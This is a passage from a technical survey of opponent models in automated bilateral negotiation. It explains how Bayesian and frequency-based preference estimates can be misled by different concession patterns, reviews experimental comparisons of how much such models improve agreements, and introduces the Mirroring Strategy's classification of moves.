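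The tit-for-tat tactics of Faratin and colleagues work on one issue at a time, which can make concessions particularly misleading. The buyer cares most about delivery, so it concedes on price and offers (0, 0), (0.25, 0) and (0.5, 0). If a price-heavy supplier copies each change on the same issue, it offers (1, 1), (0.75, 1) and (0.5, 1). These offers and their results mirror those in the original example, with price and delivery exchanged. The Bayesian buyer assigns a probability of 0.96 to the supplier being delivery-heavy, and HardHeaded's model gives delivery a weight of 0.59. The buyer has mistaken its own priorities for the supplier's. It expects both sides to care most about the same issue, so it may overlook the trade at (1, 0) that would give each of them 2/3.

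If the supplier instead matches the overall size of the buyer's concessions, the buyer controls how fast the supplier concedes. Suppose the buyer doubles its concessions, so the supplier gives up half the delivery range in a round instead of a quarter. Under the curve 1 − 0.05t, the implied delivery weight falls from 0.2 to 0.1. If the buyer stops conceding, the supplier stops too, and the buyer faces the problem of the repeated offer.

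A negotiator can test for this kind of opponent by varying its own moves. *How to Recognize and Explain Bidding Strategies in Negotiation Support Systems* (Koeman, Hindriks and colleagues, 2021) describes such a test for the Pocket Negotiator, a program that advises people while they bargain. The test distinguishes four strategies: hardheaded, conceder, tit-for-tat and random. The user starts with the offer that is best for them and then makes a moderate concession of around 0.1. If the opponent concedes noticeably in response, it could be a conceder or a tit-for-tat player, so the user next asks for somewhat more. A conceder keeps conceding or stands still, whereas a tit-for-tat player also asks for more. In a final round, the user barely moves, which helps to rule out an opponent that fit the pattern by chance.

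According to Koeman and colleagues, the test identifies the strategy within three or four rounds, unless the opponent chooses at random. But the user must make at least one deliberately selfish offer, and the test measures the opponent's moves by the user's own utility. The large concession from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.75), which leaves the buyer's utility unchanged, would therefore count as no movement, and the test might classify a generous supplier as hardheaded. A buyer who learns that an opponent plays tit-for-tat knows that a fixed curve is the wrong way to estimate its weights, but still does not know what the weights are.

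### An opponent that tries to please the buyer

Many agents have an opponent model of their own and use it to choose, among offers equally good for themselves, the one it predicts the other side would prefer. Their concessions then reflect their estimate of the other side's preferences as well as their own preferences.

A supplier that weights price and delivery equally loses 1/8 in utility with each step, whichever issue it concedes on. If it has worked out that the buyer cares most about delivery, it will concede there and offer (1, 1), (1, 0.75) and (1, 0.5). These are the same three offers as before, now from a third kind of supplier. The buyer again concludes that the supplier is price-heavy, with a probability of 0.96 from the Bayesian model and a price weight of 0.59 from the frequency model. If the supplier had misjudged the buyer and conceded on price instead, the buyer would have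 concluded that the same supplier was delivery-heavy.

This error often matters little, because a supplier that models the buyer well already proposes good trades. Baarslag and colleagues suggested that this is why opponent models brought little or no benefit against HardHeaded, which uses one itself. The error matters more when the buyer uses the weights to measure concessions. The buyer would estimate this supplier's loss from each step at little more than 1/12 instead of 1/8.

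Buffett and colleagues designed a learning method for a related type of opponent, which proposes whichever of its currently acceptable offers is most similar to what the agent has asked for. As Baarslag and colleagues describe in their survey, if a new offer is more similar to the agent's requests than all the previous ones, the opponent must value it less than all of them, since otherwise it would have proposed it earlier. The agent can infer this even though the opponent does not concede on every turn. However, the agent must know how the opponent measures similarity, or at least use a similar measure, and it learns only how the opponent ranks the offers it has actually made.

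### Constraints, changed preferences and linked issues

A supplier may refuse to move on an issue because it cannot, not because the issue matters much to it. Suppose the price-heavy supplier has no free production capacity for the earlier half of the delivery range. After (1, 1), (1, 0.75) and (1, 0.5), it cannot concede any further on delivery and lowers its price instead, offering (0.75, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). HardHeaded's model counts two rounds in which only delivery stayed the same and raises delivery's weight from 0.41 to 0.52, so delivery now appears more important than price. The Bayesian model, still using the curve 1 − 0.05t, instead raises the probability of the price-heavy hypothesis to 0.99.

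The Bayesian model is right in this case, but the offers alone do not show whether the supplier has reached a limit or changed its priorities. The same five offers could also come from a supplier that cared more about price at first, then received a large order that made early delivery much more costly. If that supplier now cares more about delivery, conceding on price makes sense, and HardHeaded's answer is the better one.

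Opponent models nearly always assume that preferences stay fixed throughout the negotiation. An agent can guard against changes by giving recent offers more weight. Lau and colleagues do this in a method for predicting which offers an opponent will accept, partly because an opponent may accept near the deadline what it refused at the start. Discounting early offers leaves enough evidence when programs have exchanged thousands of offers, but very little when they have exchanged ten.

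Additive utility can also fail altogether. Suppose the supplier ships either by air, which is fast and expensive, or by sea, which is slow and cheap. It alternates between offering air freight at (1, 0) and sea freight at (0.5, 1), which are equally profitable. A frequency model counts the values of each issue separately, so it gives top scores to both prices and both delivery dates. It therefore estimates that (0.5, 0), air freight at the price of sea freight, is worth as much to the supplier as either offer. Both issues also change in every round, so HardHeaded's weights stay at 1/2.

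The Bayesian model can fit the two offers with weights that favor price and make each offer worth 2/3. It then predicts that (0.75, 0.5) is also worth 2/3, although the supplier may be unable to ship at that speed. Further offers by air or sea would not expose the mistake within the additive model.

Robu and colleagues used utility graphs to handle linked issues in negotiations over which items to include in a bundle. Each item is a node, and a link joins items whose value depends on each other. For example, a left shoe makes a right shoe more valuable, while a second right shoe adds little. The value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its linked groups. When the opponent asks for a bundle, the agent strengthens the corresponding links and weakens the others. The agent needs a reasonable graph to start with, which Robu and La Poutré derived from a database of earlier negotiations. A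 buyer meeting a supplier for the first time would not have such a database.

### When the opponent is a person

People also concede for reasons that have little to do with their priorities. Someone who thinks it fair to meet halfway on everything might offer (1, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (0.5, 0.5). These offers are worth 1, 0.75 and 0.5 whether price or delivery matters more, so the Bayesian probabilities for the two sets of weights do not change. Both issues change every time, so HardHeaded's weights stay equal too. Neither model favours the wrong issue, but a buyer following the advice to hold firm when the probabilities are flat would become stubborn towards an unusually cooperative partner.

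Round numbers are more likely to cause a wrong estimate. Suppose the price can be anything from $10,000 to $12,000, and the supplier's negotiator drops from $12,000 to $11,000 because $11,000 is the next round figure. In the notation of the example, the offer goes from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1). With the slow curve and σ at 0.1, this move raises the probability that the supplier is delivery-heavy from 0.5 to 0.97. HardHeaded's model ignores the size of a change. This is normally a weakness, but here it limits the error, and the delivery weight rises only to 0.55.

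Koeman and colleagues list several explanations for an offer that leaves both sides worse off than they need to be. The opponent may not realise that a better offer exists, since people often find this hard to see when negotiating several issues. The estimate of the opponent's preferences may be wrong, or the opponent may be trying to be unpredictable. More than one explanation can be true at the same time, and each calls for a different response.

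Their program therefore checks the opponent's moves against the strategy the user thinks the opponent is following. It works out which types of move would fit that strategy in each round and points out any move that does not fit. For example, a hardheaded opponent should barely change its offers, and a conceder should keep improving them. If the user guesses that the opponent is random, the program can never point out a mismatch, because any move fits that guess.

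In an experiment with more than 100 participants, people identified their opponent's strategy correctly more often when the program gave explanations. Suggesting strategies that would fit the observed moves helped more than explaining why the user's guess did not fit. The experiment tested how well people recognise strategies, but did not measure how often their own concessions depart from their priorities. The results suggest that people can use help identifying an opponent's strategy, which Bayesian models usually assume.

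The small number of rounds also changes which errors matter. According to Koeman and colleagues, negotiations in the United States typically last no more than three rounds, while haggling in North African markets goes on much longer. A three-round negotiation ends well before the eighth offer, when the hardliner example goes wrong. But three offers are enough to confuse a fast concession on delivery with a slow one that reflects a preference for price.

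Records of earlier negotiations with people can partly replace a theory of how people concede. Oshrat and colleagues, also covered in the survey, used a database of negotiations with people whose preferences were known. They treated every offer a person had made or accepted as acceptable to that person and estimated how likely the person was to accept each of the other offers. The method still requires knowledge of the current opponent's preferences, or a reliable way to match the opponent to one of a few known profiles.

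### Learning the speed as well as the weights

Instead of assuming one concession curve, the buyer can consider several and let Bayes' rule choose among them. Each hypothesis then combines a set of weights with a speed. With two sets of weights and the two curves from the beginning of this section, there are four combinations, each with a starting probability of 0.25. After the supplier's three offers and with σ at 0.1, the probabilities are:

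| Supplier's weights | Concedes 0.05 per round | Concedes 1/6 per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-heavy | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Delivery-heavy | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The buyer no longer makes a confident mistake, but it knows hardly more about the weights than it did before the first offer. It has learned only that a supplier that concedes slowly probably gives more weight to price, and one that concedes quickly probably gives more weight to delivery. Adding a concession speed of 0 would also solve the problem of the repeated offer, since a supplier that likes (1, 1) and never concedes would behave exactly as the hardliner does.

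To learn more, the buyer needs to see concessions on both issues. Suppose the supplier gives up half the delivery range in one round and a quarter of the price range in the next. If it concedes at a constant speed, the two moves reduce its utility by the same amount, so price must have twice the weight of delivery. The buyer can infer this without knowing the speed, but must assume it is constant. An opponent that copies the buyer or is nearing a deadline will not concede at a constant speed. Every additional curve also multiplies the number of hypotheses, which was already the main obstacle for the full Bayesian algorithm.

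The task is easier when only one issue, such as price, is open, because everyone knows which direction counts as a concession and there are no issue weights to confuse with the speed of concession. According to Baarslag and colleagues' survey, Yu and colleagues combined regression with Bayesian learning in this setting to estimate an opponent's reservation value and deadline. The survey described extending such methods to several issues as an open problem. More recently, Ma, Wu and colleagues, in *BDI-based Opponent Modeling and Strategy Generation for Multi-Issue Negotiation*, criticised existing approaches for often treating preference learning and trend prediction in isolation.

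*IAMhaggler*, by Williams, Robu and colleagues, describes an agent with this separation. The agent records the best offer it has received so far, measured by its own utility, and fits the curve U₀ + eᵃtᵇ to these values, where U₀ is the utility of the opponent's first offer. It uses the curve to set its own rate of concession. A separate Bayesian model, with its own assumption about how the opponent concedes, estimates preferences on issues that have no natural order, such as colour. The fitted curve cannot replace that assumption, because it tracks only the agent's own utility. In the running example, the three offers raise the buyer's utility by 1/6 per round, from 0 to 1/3, whether the supplier is price-heavy, delivery-heavy or indifferent between the two issues.

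The same research group later dropped the preference model. *Using Gaussian Processes to Optimise Concession in Complex Negotiations against Unknown Opponents*, by Williams, Robu and colleagues, describes an agent that predicts only how good the opponent's future offers will be for the agent. A small change for the opponent can look like a large one to the agent, so it uses only the best offer from each time window, which smooths out some of the noise. It then extends this series with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a prediction together with its uncertainty. From the predictions, the agent works out when the opponent's offers are likely to be most valuable, after discounting for delay, and sets its concessions accordingly. The calculation does not use the opponent's weights, so the errors described above cannot affect it. But without a preference model the agent has no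 way to identify good trades, so it picks more or less at random among offers with the utility it wants and relies on making a great many of them.

Chang and Fujita kept the preference model but replaced its concession curve with a weaker assumption, that the opponent tends to concede over time. If a hypothesis implies that the latest offer is worth more to the opponent than the one before, its likelihood is proportional to exp(−δ/(2σ²)), where δ is the increase. If the offer is worth the same or less, the likelihood stays at its maximum, however large the drop. Repeated offers therefore leave the buyer's beliefs unchanged, so a hardliner cannot push the buyer towards a false hypothesis.

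The supplier's three offers don't change the buyer's estimate either, because their value to the supplier decreases under both sets of weights. The buyer begins to learn only when the supplier trades one issue against the other. For example, a move from (1, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.75) is a concession for a price-heavy supplier, whose value drops from 0.83 to 0.75, but would be a gain for a delivery-heavy supplier, whose value would rise from 0.67 to 0.75. With σ at 0.1, the probability of the price-heavy hypothesis rises to 0.98.

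Against the opponent that made most of its concessions at the very start, this model's estimates had a correlation of 0.78 with the true utilities, while the older models' estimates had negative correlations. In most of the other cases, Hao and Leung's model, which only counts how often each value appears, was more accurate over the whole negotiation. The new model also has difficulty with reciprocating agents, because an agent that responds to a selfish offer by asking for more violates even the weak assumption that opponents tend to concede.

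## How much opponent models improve agreements in tests

A more accurate estimate of the opponent's preferences helps an agent only if it leads to better agreements. Early tests could not isolate this benefit, because Hindriks and Tykhonov's learning agent also differed from ABMP in how it conceded and searched for offers.

Hendrikx argued in *Evaluating the Quality of Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiations* (2012) that a fair comparison must change only the opponent model. Otherwise a good model can look bad because its agent concedes too quickly. Hendrikx and others therefore split existing agents into three interchangeable components: a bidding strategy, an opponent model and an acceptance strategy.

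### A comparison of 17,920 negotiations

Baarslag and colleagues, including Hendrikx, used this approach to compare six opponent models from agents built for the competitions of 2010 to 2012. They put each model into the same time-dependent agent. On every turn, the agent took a target utility from its concession curve, collected the offers worth about that much to itself, and chose the one the model predicted would be best for the opponent. They ran four versions of the agent, with β at 0.1, 0.2, 1 and 2, so some conceded very late and others early. As benchmarks, they also ran the agent with no model and with perfect knowledge of the opponent's utility function.

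The eight opponents included four time-dependent agents, one of which never conceded. A fifth opponent went through all possible offers in decreasing order of utility to itself. The other three were the competition agents HardHeaded, Gahboninho and IAMcrazyHaggler. The seven scenarios had between 27 and 188,160 possible offers. The tests comprised 17,920 negotiations, which would take one computer nearly two months to run.

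The researchers used two kinds of deadline. In the real-time setting, a negotiation lasted at most three minutes, including the time agents spent on calculation. In the round-based setting, the clock stopped during each round, so agents could take as long as they liked to update their models.

| Opponent model | Average utility, real time | Average rounds, real time | Average utility, round-based |
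|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0.7285 | 7,220 | 0.7235 |
| HardHeaded (frequency) | 0.7260 | 7,218 | 0.7196 |
| Agent X (frequency) | 0.7257 | 7,231 | 0.7191 |
| N.A.S.H. (frequency) | 0.7257 | 7,198 | 0.7192 |
| IAMhaggler (Bayesian) | 0.7178 | 7,004 | 0.7111 |
| Smith (frequency) | 0.7156 | 4,745 | 0.7199 |
| No model | 0.7125 | 7,352 | 0.7050 |
| Scalable Bayesian | 0.7077 | 4,836 | 0.7124 |

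In real-time negotiations, HardHeaded's model, a simple counting rule, raised the agent's utility by 0.0135, or about 2%. Perfect knowledge of the opponent raised it by only 0.0160, so the model achieved 84% of the possible improvement. When time was not counted, Smith's model did best, gaining 0.0149 of a possible 0.0185, or 81%.

### Why perfect knowledge added so little

Even perfect knowledge of the opponent's preferences could improve agreements only a little, partly because the agents made so many offers. An agent with no model picks at random among offers it values equally, but over thousands of rounds it is likely to make some that suit the opponent. In real-time negotiations, its deals were on average only 0.0059 from the Pareto frontier. HardHeaded's model reduced this distance to 0.0017, and perfect knowledge reduced it to 0.0007. A negotiator with ten rounds would have fewer chances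 to find a good offer by luck.

The gain was also limited because the agent used its model only to choose among offers that were equally good for itself. The model therefore could not directly raise the agent's demands. It could only help the agent find an acceptable offer sooner, before it had to concede further. With perfect knowledge of the opponent, the agent reached deals an average of about three seconds earlier in a three-minute negotiation.

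The opponent probably gained as well. Deals made with HardHeaded's model were on average 0.025 closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky point, a benchmark of fairness. This is more than the agent's own improvement.

The ceiling of 0.0160 does not apply when an agent uses its estimate in other ways, such as to locate the Nash point or to judge how much the opponent has conceded. The quality of the estimate might have a larger effect, good or bad, on a tit-for-tat agent that measures concessions with its model.

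### The cost of computing time

Two of the models calculated slowly enough to change the ranking. In real time, agents with Smith's model or the scalable Bayesian model completed about a third fewer rounds than agents with no model, which left them fewer chances to try different offers. When calculation time didn't count against the agents, Smith's model rose from fifth of the six models to first. The scalable Bayesian model went from a loss of 0.0048 compared with no model to a gain of 0.0074.

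The averages in the two settings are not directly comparable because agents exchanged far fewer offers in the round-based one. Even agents with perfect knowledge of the opponent's priorities achieved lower utility there. The useful comparison is between each model and no model in the same setting.

Computing time does not fully explain why the Bayesian models did worse. All four frequency models beat both Bayesian models by at least 0.0067 even when computing time did not count. IAMhaggler's Bayesian model was fast, completing about 7,000 rounds in real time, yet it gained only 0.0053. Baarslag and colleagues concluded that frequency models did better both because they were faster and because they relied on weaker assumptions about the opponent's strategy.

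### Results by opponent

The gain varies widely around the average, depending on the opponent. The next table shows how much each model changed the agent's utility in real time, compared with no model.

| Opponent | Perfect knowledge | HardHeaded's model | IAMhaggler's Bayesian model | Scalable Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never concedes | 0.0085 | 0.0085 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Time-dependent, β = 0.2 | 0.0015 | 0.0013 | 0.0003 | −0.0033 |
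| Time-dependent, β = 1 | 0.0008 | −0.0002 | −0.0021 | −0.0055 |
| Time-dependent, β = 2 | 0.0022 | 0.0019 | −0.0001 | −0.0058 |
| All offers in decreasing order | 0.0060 | 0.0060 | −0.0046 | −0.0535 |
| Gahboninho | 0.0676 | 0.0515 | 0.0511 | 0.0458 |
| HardHeaded | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0039 | −0.0128 |
| IAMcrazyHaggler | 0.0399 | 0.0388 | −0.0066 | −0.0036 |

Gahboninho and IAMcrazyHaggler account for 84% of the gain from perfect knowledge, and for the same share of the gain from HardHeaded's model. Against the other six opponents, the gain from perfect knowledge averaged only 0.0034. The overall figure of 0.0135 therefore depends heavily on the choice of opponents. Opponent models would have looked much more useful in a tournament with more agents like Gahboninho.

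Baarslag and colleagues expected models to help most against competitive opponents, because such opponents accept few offers and an agent without a model can easily miss them. This was true of Gahboninho and IAMcrazyHaggler but not of HardHeaded, which has a good model of its own. The same reasoning suggests that a model should help an agent more when the agent itself is competitive. The gain from using HardHeaded's model was 0.0156 for the agent that conceded latest (β = 0.1) and 0.0128 for the one that conceded earliest (β = 2).

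The scalable Bayesian model did worst against the opponent that offered everything in decreasing order of utility, losing 0.0535 even though this opponent reveals its preferences very clearly. Without this opponent, the model would have averaged a gain of 0.0021 instead of a loss. One likely reason is that the opponent's rate of concession depends on the number of possible offers. With 27 offers, it reaches the bottom of its list in 27 turns. With 188,160, it would get through less than 4% of the list in 7,200 turns, so its utility would barely fall. The Bayesian model assumes the same rate of concession in both cases. The model's slowness may also have contributed, since Smith's slow frequency model lost utility against this opponent too, though only 0.0113.

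The frequency models gained between 0.0285 and 0.0388 against IAMcrazyHaggler, which makes random offers, while both Bayesian models lost a little. Against the agent that never conceded, three frequency models gained as much as perfect knowledge did, and the Bayesian models gained nothing.

Differences of a few thousandths are weak evidence. Against HardHeaded, IAMhaggler's model appears to have done better than perfect knowledge (0.0039 compared with 0.0015). This may be chance, or the best offer for the opponent may not always be the best one to make.

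### Large scenarios and sparse frontiers

Models helped most when there were many possible offers and few of them were efficient. The gain from perfect knowledge was about 0.001 in the three smallest scenarios, which had 27 to 384 possible offers, 0.022 in the three medium-sized ones, and 0.041 in Travel, the largest. The four best models averaged similar gains of 0.002, 0.018 and 0.039.

Baarslag and colleagues measured how sparse the Pareto frontier was by the average distance from each possible offer to the nearest offer on the frontier. When this distance is large, an agent that picks an offer at random is likely to waste utility that the opponent could have had. The gain from perfect knowledge was 0.001 in scenarios where the distance was small, 0.013 where it was medium and 0.035 where it was large. The gain from the four best models had a correlation of 0.78 with this distance, 0.63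 with the number of offers and only 0.26 with how strongly the parties' interests conflicted.

These correlations rest on seven scenarios, and Travel scores high on both size and distance. Grocery and Car help to separate the effects of size and distance. The published averages imply that perfect knowledge added about 0.03 in Grocery, which has only 1,600 possible offers but a sparse frontier. It added almost nothing in Car, which has 15,625 offers, most of them already close to the frontier. Size alone therefore does not make a model useful. Nearly all the gain in the experiment came from Travel, Grocery and a scenario about an employment contract.

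### From accuracy to better deals

Baarslag (2014), in *What to Bid and When to Stop*, examined how a model's accuracy relates to the agent's results. This doctoral thesis includes work first published in 2013 that compared three groups of accuracy measures:

- Measures for all offers compare the estimated and true utilities of every possible offer. They include the correlation between the two and the share of pairs of offers that the model ranks in the wrong order.
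- Measures for issue weights make the same comparisons for the weights alone.
- Measures for the Pareto frontier check how well the model identifies efficient offers. One of them takes the offers that the model places on the frontier, looks up their true utilities, and compares the area under them with the area under the real frontier.

Baarslag tested the models' accuracy by recording 1,395 sequences of up to 5,000 offers in 45 scenarios and giving the same sequences to every model. The opponents never accepted or reacted to an offer, so no model could influence the offers it received. Some opponents conceded on a schedule, some made random offers, and some started with modest demands and then asked for more.

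Many of the models became less accurate as they received more offers. Frequency models treat early and late offers alike, so when an opponent concedes, the models gradually raise their scores for values that it likes less. The Bayesian models lost accuracy because the concession curves they assumed fitted the opponents less well over time. Baarslag also tested versions that were given the opponent's true curve. These improved steadily against conceding opponents but were still far less accurate than the best counting model.

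That model came from CUHK Agent and used only the first 100 different offers. It scores an offer by adding up how often each of its values has appeared and dividing by the highest possible total. The counts contain some information about weights, although Baarslag classed the model with those that give all issues equal weight. In the running example, the supplier offers (1, 1), (1, 0.75) and (1, 0.5). The highest price has a count of 3 and each of the three delivery dates has a count of 1, so the highest possible total is 4. The offer (1, 0) scores 3/4, close to its true value of 2/3 to a price-heavy supplier. The model fails when the early offers are misleading, and it did poorly against opponents that asked for their favourite values only later.

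A second experiment, with 44,800 negotiations of up to 1,000 rounds, measured the effect on results. Baarslag chose tough bidding strategies and large, competitive scenarios, where a good model should be valuable. Performance rose almost linearly with accuracy. At 70% accuracy, it reached 90% of its upper limit, and the frequency and counting models performed nearly as well as perfect knowledge. They did well despite losing accuracy over time because many negotiations ended in agreement before the later offers could do much damage.

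Baarslag set the bottom of the scale at a model that reverses the opponent's true preferences, which is worse than having no model, so the 90% figure is not the share of the possible gain over having no model. If an agent with no model scored 50%, for example, a score of 90% would mean 80% of the benefit that perfect knowledge adds over having no model.

The Bayesian models did worse than no model, even when they were given the opponent's actual concession speed. They did only slightly better than assuming that the opponent's preferences were the exact opposite of the agent's. This suggests that assuming the wrong concession curve was not their only problem.

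The best predictor of performance was the measure that compares areas under the frontier, followed by the two measures for all offers. Measures of issue weights alone were poor predictors, because which offers are good for the opponent also depends on which values the opponent prefers. This also limits what one can conclude from tests that report only the order of the weights, such as the comparison by Tunalı and colleagues.

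### Bidding, accepting and modelling

Another study, published in Baarslag's thesis and at the 2014 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI), measured how much the opponent model matters compared with the bidding and acceptance strategies. It combined 11 bidding strategies, 6 options for the opponent model (including none) and 24 acceptance strategies into 1,584 agents. These agents negotiated with seven opponents in five scenarios, for 277,200 negotiations of up to 3,000 rounds each.

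Baarslag measured the importance of a component by the share of the variation in utility that it explained:

η² = Σⱼ nⱼ(x̄ⱼ − x̄)² / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is the average utility of agent i, x̄ is the average over all agents, and x̄ⱼ is the average over the nⱼ agents that share the same version of the component, such as the same opponent model. If the choice of opponent model made no difference, all the group averages would be equal and η² would be 0.

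| Source of variation | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Bidding strategy | 58.2% |
| Acceptance strategy | 11.8% |
| Opponent model | 3.5% |
| Bidding and acceptance together | 11.4% |
| Bidding and opponent model together | 8.5% |
| Opponent model and acceptance together | 1.4% |
| All three together | 5.1% |

The last four rows show interactions, meaning effects that depend on the combination of components. The interaction between bidding and the opponent model explains more than twice as much as the model alone, so the value of an estimate depends heavily on how the bidding strategy uses it.

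Agents with no opponent model averaged 0.69, and those with any of the five models averaged about 0.72. A difference of this size could have separated first place from fifth in the 2012 competition. The choice of bidding strategy mattered far more, with averages ranging from 0.63 for the worst to 0.79 for the best. Averages for acceptance strategies ranged from 0.65 to 0.75.

Baarslag also sorted the versions of each component into strong, medium and weak groups. Agents with three strong components averaged 0.790. Replacing the strong opponent model with a weak one lowered this to 0.761, while a weak acceptance strategy lowered it to 0.726 and a weak bidding strategy to 0.669. Baarslag concluded that existing preference models were already good enough and that designers should focus on bidding and acceptance, including ways to predict how the opponent will bid and accept.

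η² depends on which alternatives a study includes, so opponent models could explain more or less than 3.5% of the variation in a different study. Here, the bidding strategies included very weak ones, such as Conceder, which increased the variation explained by bidding strategy. In contrast, five of the six model options performed almost equally well. If half of the agents, rather than a sixth, had lacked a model, the same difference of 0.03 would have explained about 6% of the variation.

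These shares also depended on the opponent. Against an opponent that conceded extremely late, the bidding strategy explained 77% of the variation and the acceptance strategy 5%. Against one that conceded extremely early, they explained 42% and 45%. The opponent model alone explained at most 1.4% against any of the four time-dependent opponents in this part of the study. This fits the earlier comparison, where even perfect knowledge helped little against such agents.

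### Evidence since 2022

More recent research has not displaced frequency models. Pocola (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, noted that heuristic techniques, rather than machine learning, had historically dominated the field. *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* (2022) describes a learning agent that still estimates preferences by counting values and comparing separate windows of offers. The Bayesian approach has also improved. Chang and Fujita reported that their version was more accurate, but that does not show how much better the resulting deals would be.

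The success of MiCRO, which has no opponent model, is a more serious challenge. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) attributes it to the classic test scenarios, in which an agent can win without knowing its opponent's preferences. The 2012 results support this explanation, since even perfect knowledge of those preferences gave almost no benefit in four of the seven scenarios. They also suggest that MiCRO might be less successful in scenarios like Travel, or when agents have time for only a few offers.

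Competition rankings provide little evidence on whether opponent models improve agreements. After the 2022 competition, the organisers reran it unofficially because one agent had contained a bug. Shymanski reports that ChargingBoul came first in the rerun with a score of 0.742, and stayed first when all agents ran without their learning mechanisms. In a later test against a different set of agents, it came tenth with 0.62. Its rank changed much more with its opponents than with whether the agents could learn.

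The gains can be larger when few deals are acceptable. In the six-party test by Konishi and colleagues, a Bayesian model based on offers alone raised agreement among at least five parties, including the two with a veto, from 76% to 92%. Only 21 of the 720 possible deals met this standard. With only 24 rounds, the agents could not try thousands of offers until one worked, as those in the 2012 comparison could. But the test used one scenario and one language model, so it does not show how much of the larger gain comes from the shorter negotiations.

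Accurate information may not help a negotiator that uses it badly. Cosentino and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-235B play both buyer and seller in negotiations over a car. Each negotiation covered ten issues, and each condition had 100 negotiations. In some conditions, one or both sides received a ranked list of what mattered to the other. Utility ranged from 0 for the worst possible contract to 1 for the ideal one.

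| Who received the list | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 |

The informed buyer gained 0.016 in utility, too little to distinguish from chance. When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss is less certain. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal also rose, from 13% to 22%.

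The information did make agreements more efficient. In a related experiment, the average distance from the Pareto frontier fell from 0.084 to 0.053 when both sides had it. But the buyer received the benefit, largely because sellers gave up features they valued without getting a higher price in return. The agents in the 2012 comparison used their opponent models only to choose among offers that were about equally good for themselves, so the models could not lead them to make this mistake.

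## The Mirroring Strategy: answering each move in kind using the estimated preferences

The Mirroring Strategy is a tit-for-tat strategy that uses an opponent model both to interpret the opponent's last move and to choose its own offer. It estimates the opponent's priorities with Hindriks and Tykhonov's Bayesian algorithm, answers each move with a similar one, and then adjusts its offer to suit the opponent. *Using opponent models for efficient negotiation* (2009) presented the strategy in two pages. Tykhonov's thesis, which also calls it the Nice Matching Strategy, gives the full algorithm and the experiments.

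### Six kinds of move

A move is the step from one offer to the same party's next offer. Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov's *Let’s dans! An analytic framework of negotiation dynamics and strategies* divides moves into six classes by their effect on both parties' utilities, building on Bosse and Jonker's earlier four classes. In the examples below, the supplier has offered (0.5, 0.5), worth 1/2 to each party, and then makes a new offer. As before, the supplier puts a weight of 2/3 on price and the buyer puts 2/3 on delivery.

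| Class | Party making the move | Other party | Supplier's new offer | Change for supplier | Change for buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | Loses | Gains or stays the same | (0.5, 0.25) | −1/12 | +1/6 |
| Selfish | Gains | Loses or stays the same | (0.75, 0.5) | +1/6 | −1/12 |
| Fortunate | Gains | Gains | (0.75, 0.25) | +1/12 | +1/12 |
| Unfortunate | Loses or stays the same | Loses | (0.25, 0.75) | −1/12 | −1/12 |
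| Nice | Stays the same | Gains | (0.75, 0) | 0 | +1/4 |
| Silent | Stays the same | Stays the same | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |

Every move belongs to exactly one class. Two different offers rarely have the same utility, so Hindriks and colleagues allow a small margin for nice and silent moves.

The concession class is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word, because the move must not hurt the other party. If it does, it is classed as an unfortunate move. Hindriks and colleagues take an example from Raiffa's account of talks between New York City and a police union. Both sides wanted to fire the police commissioner, so if either had "conceded" this point, both would have lost.

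A buyer with no opponent model sees only the last column of the table. It cannot tell a concession from a fortunate or nice move, since all three raise its own utility, or a selfish move from an unfortunate one. A wrong model is not much better. If the buyer believed that the supplier's weights were the same as its own, it would treat every gain for one party as an equal loss for the other, and so see only concessions, selfish moves and silent moves. It would mistake the fortunate and nice moves in the table for concessions and the unfortunate move for a selfish one.

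An agent also needs a model to avoid making unfortunate moves itself. Hindriks and colleagues recorded how often several agents made such moves in AMPO versus City, the ten-issue scenario based on the police talks. Against an opponent that made random offers, 36–37% of the Trade-off agent's moves were unfortunate, compared with 6–10% of the Bayesian agent's. The researchers concluded that an agent cannot avoid unfortunate moves without enough knowledge of the field or the opponent.

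An agent that makes few unfortunate moves can still make poor offers. ABMP, which concedes on every issue without modelling the opponent, made almost no unfortunate moves in this scenario. But its opponent could have received on average 0.42 more utility without ABMP receiving less, compared with 0.04 for the Bayesian agent's opponent.

### How the strategy chooses an offer

The agent opens with the offer that is best for itself. After that, it responds to each offer it receives as follows:

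1. It accepts if the offer is at least as good for itself as its own previous offer or the one it would make next.
2. Otherwise it updates its opponent model.
3. It calculates how the opponent's latest move changed both utilities, using the model for the opponent's side, and classifies the move.
4. It mirrors the move to get a target utility for each party. If its own target is below its reservation value, it ends the negotiation.
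5. It finds all offers that give it its own target utility and proposes the one that the model rates best for the opponent.

The agent mirrors the opponent's move by swapping the two sides' changes in utility. If the supplier gave up 1/12 and the buyer gained 1/6, the buyer now gives up 1/12 and tries to give the supplier 1/6. On a graph with the opponent's utility on the horizontal axis and the agent's on the vertical axis, this swap is a reflection in the diagonal.

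When the supplier moves from (1, 0.75) to (1, 0.5), it gives up 1/12 and the buyer gains 1/6. Suppose the buyer knows the supplier's weights and its own last offer was (0.25, 0), worth 11/12 to the buyer and 1/6 to the supplier. To mirror the supplier's move, the buyer looks for an offer worth 5/6 to itself and 1/3 to the supplier. Two offers are worth 5/6 to the buyer: (0, 0.25), which gives the supplier 1/12, and (0.5, 0), which gives it 1/3. The buyer therefore proposes (0.5, 0).

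A buyer that estimated the weights from the supplier's three offers, assigning a probability of 0.96 to price-heavy weights, would calculate the supplier's loss as 0.087 instead of 0.083, a difference too small to change the reply.

### Reflection or negation?

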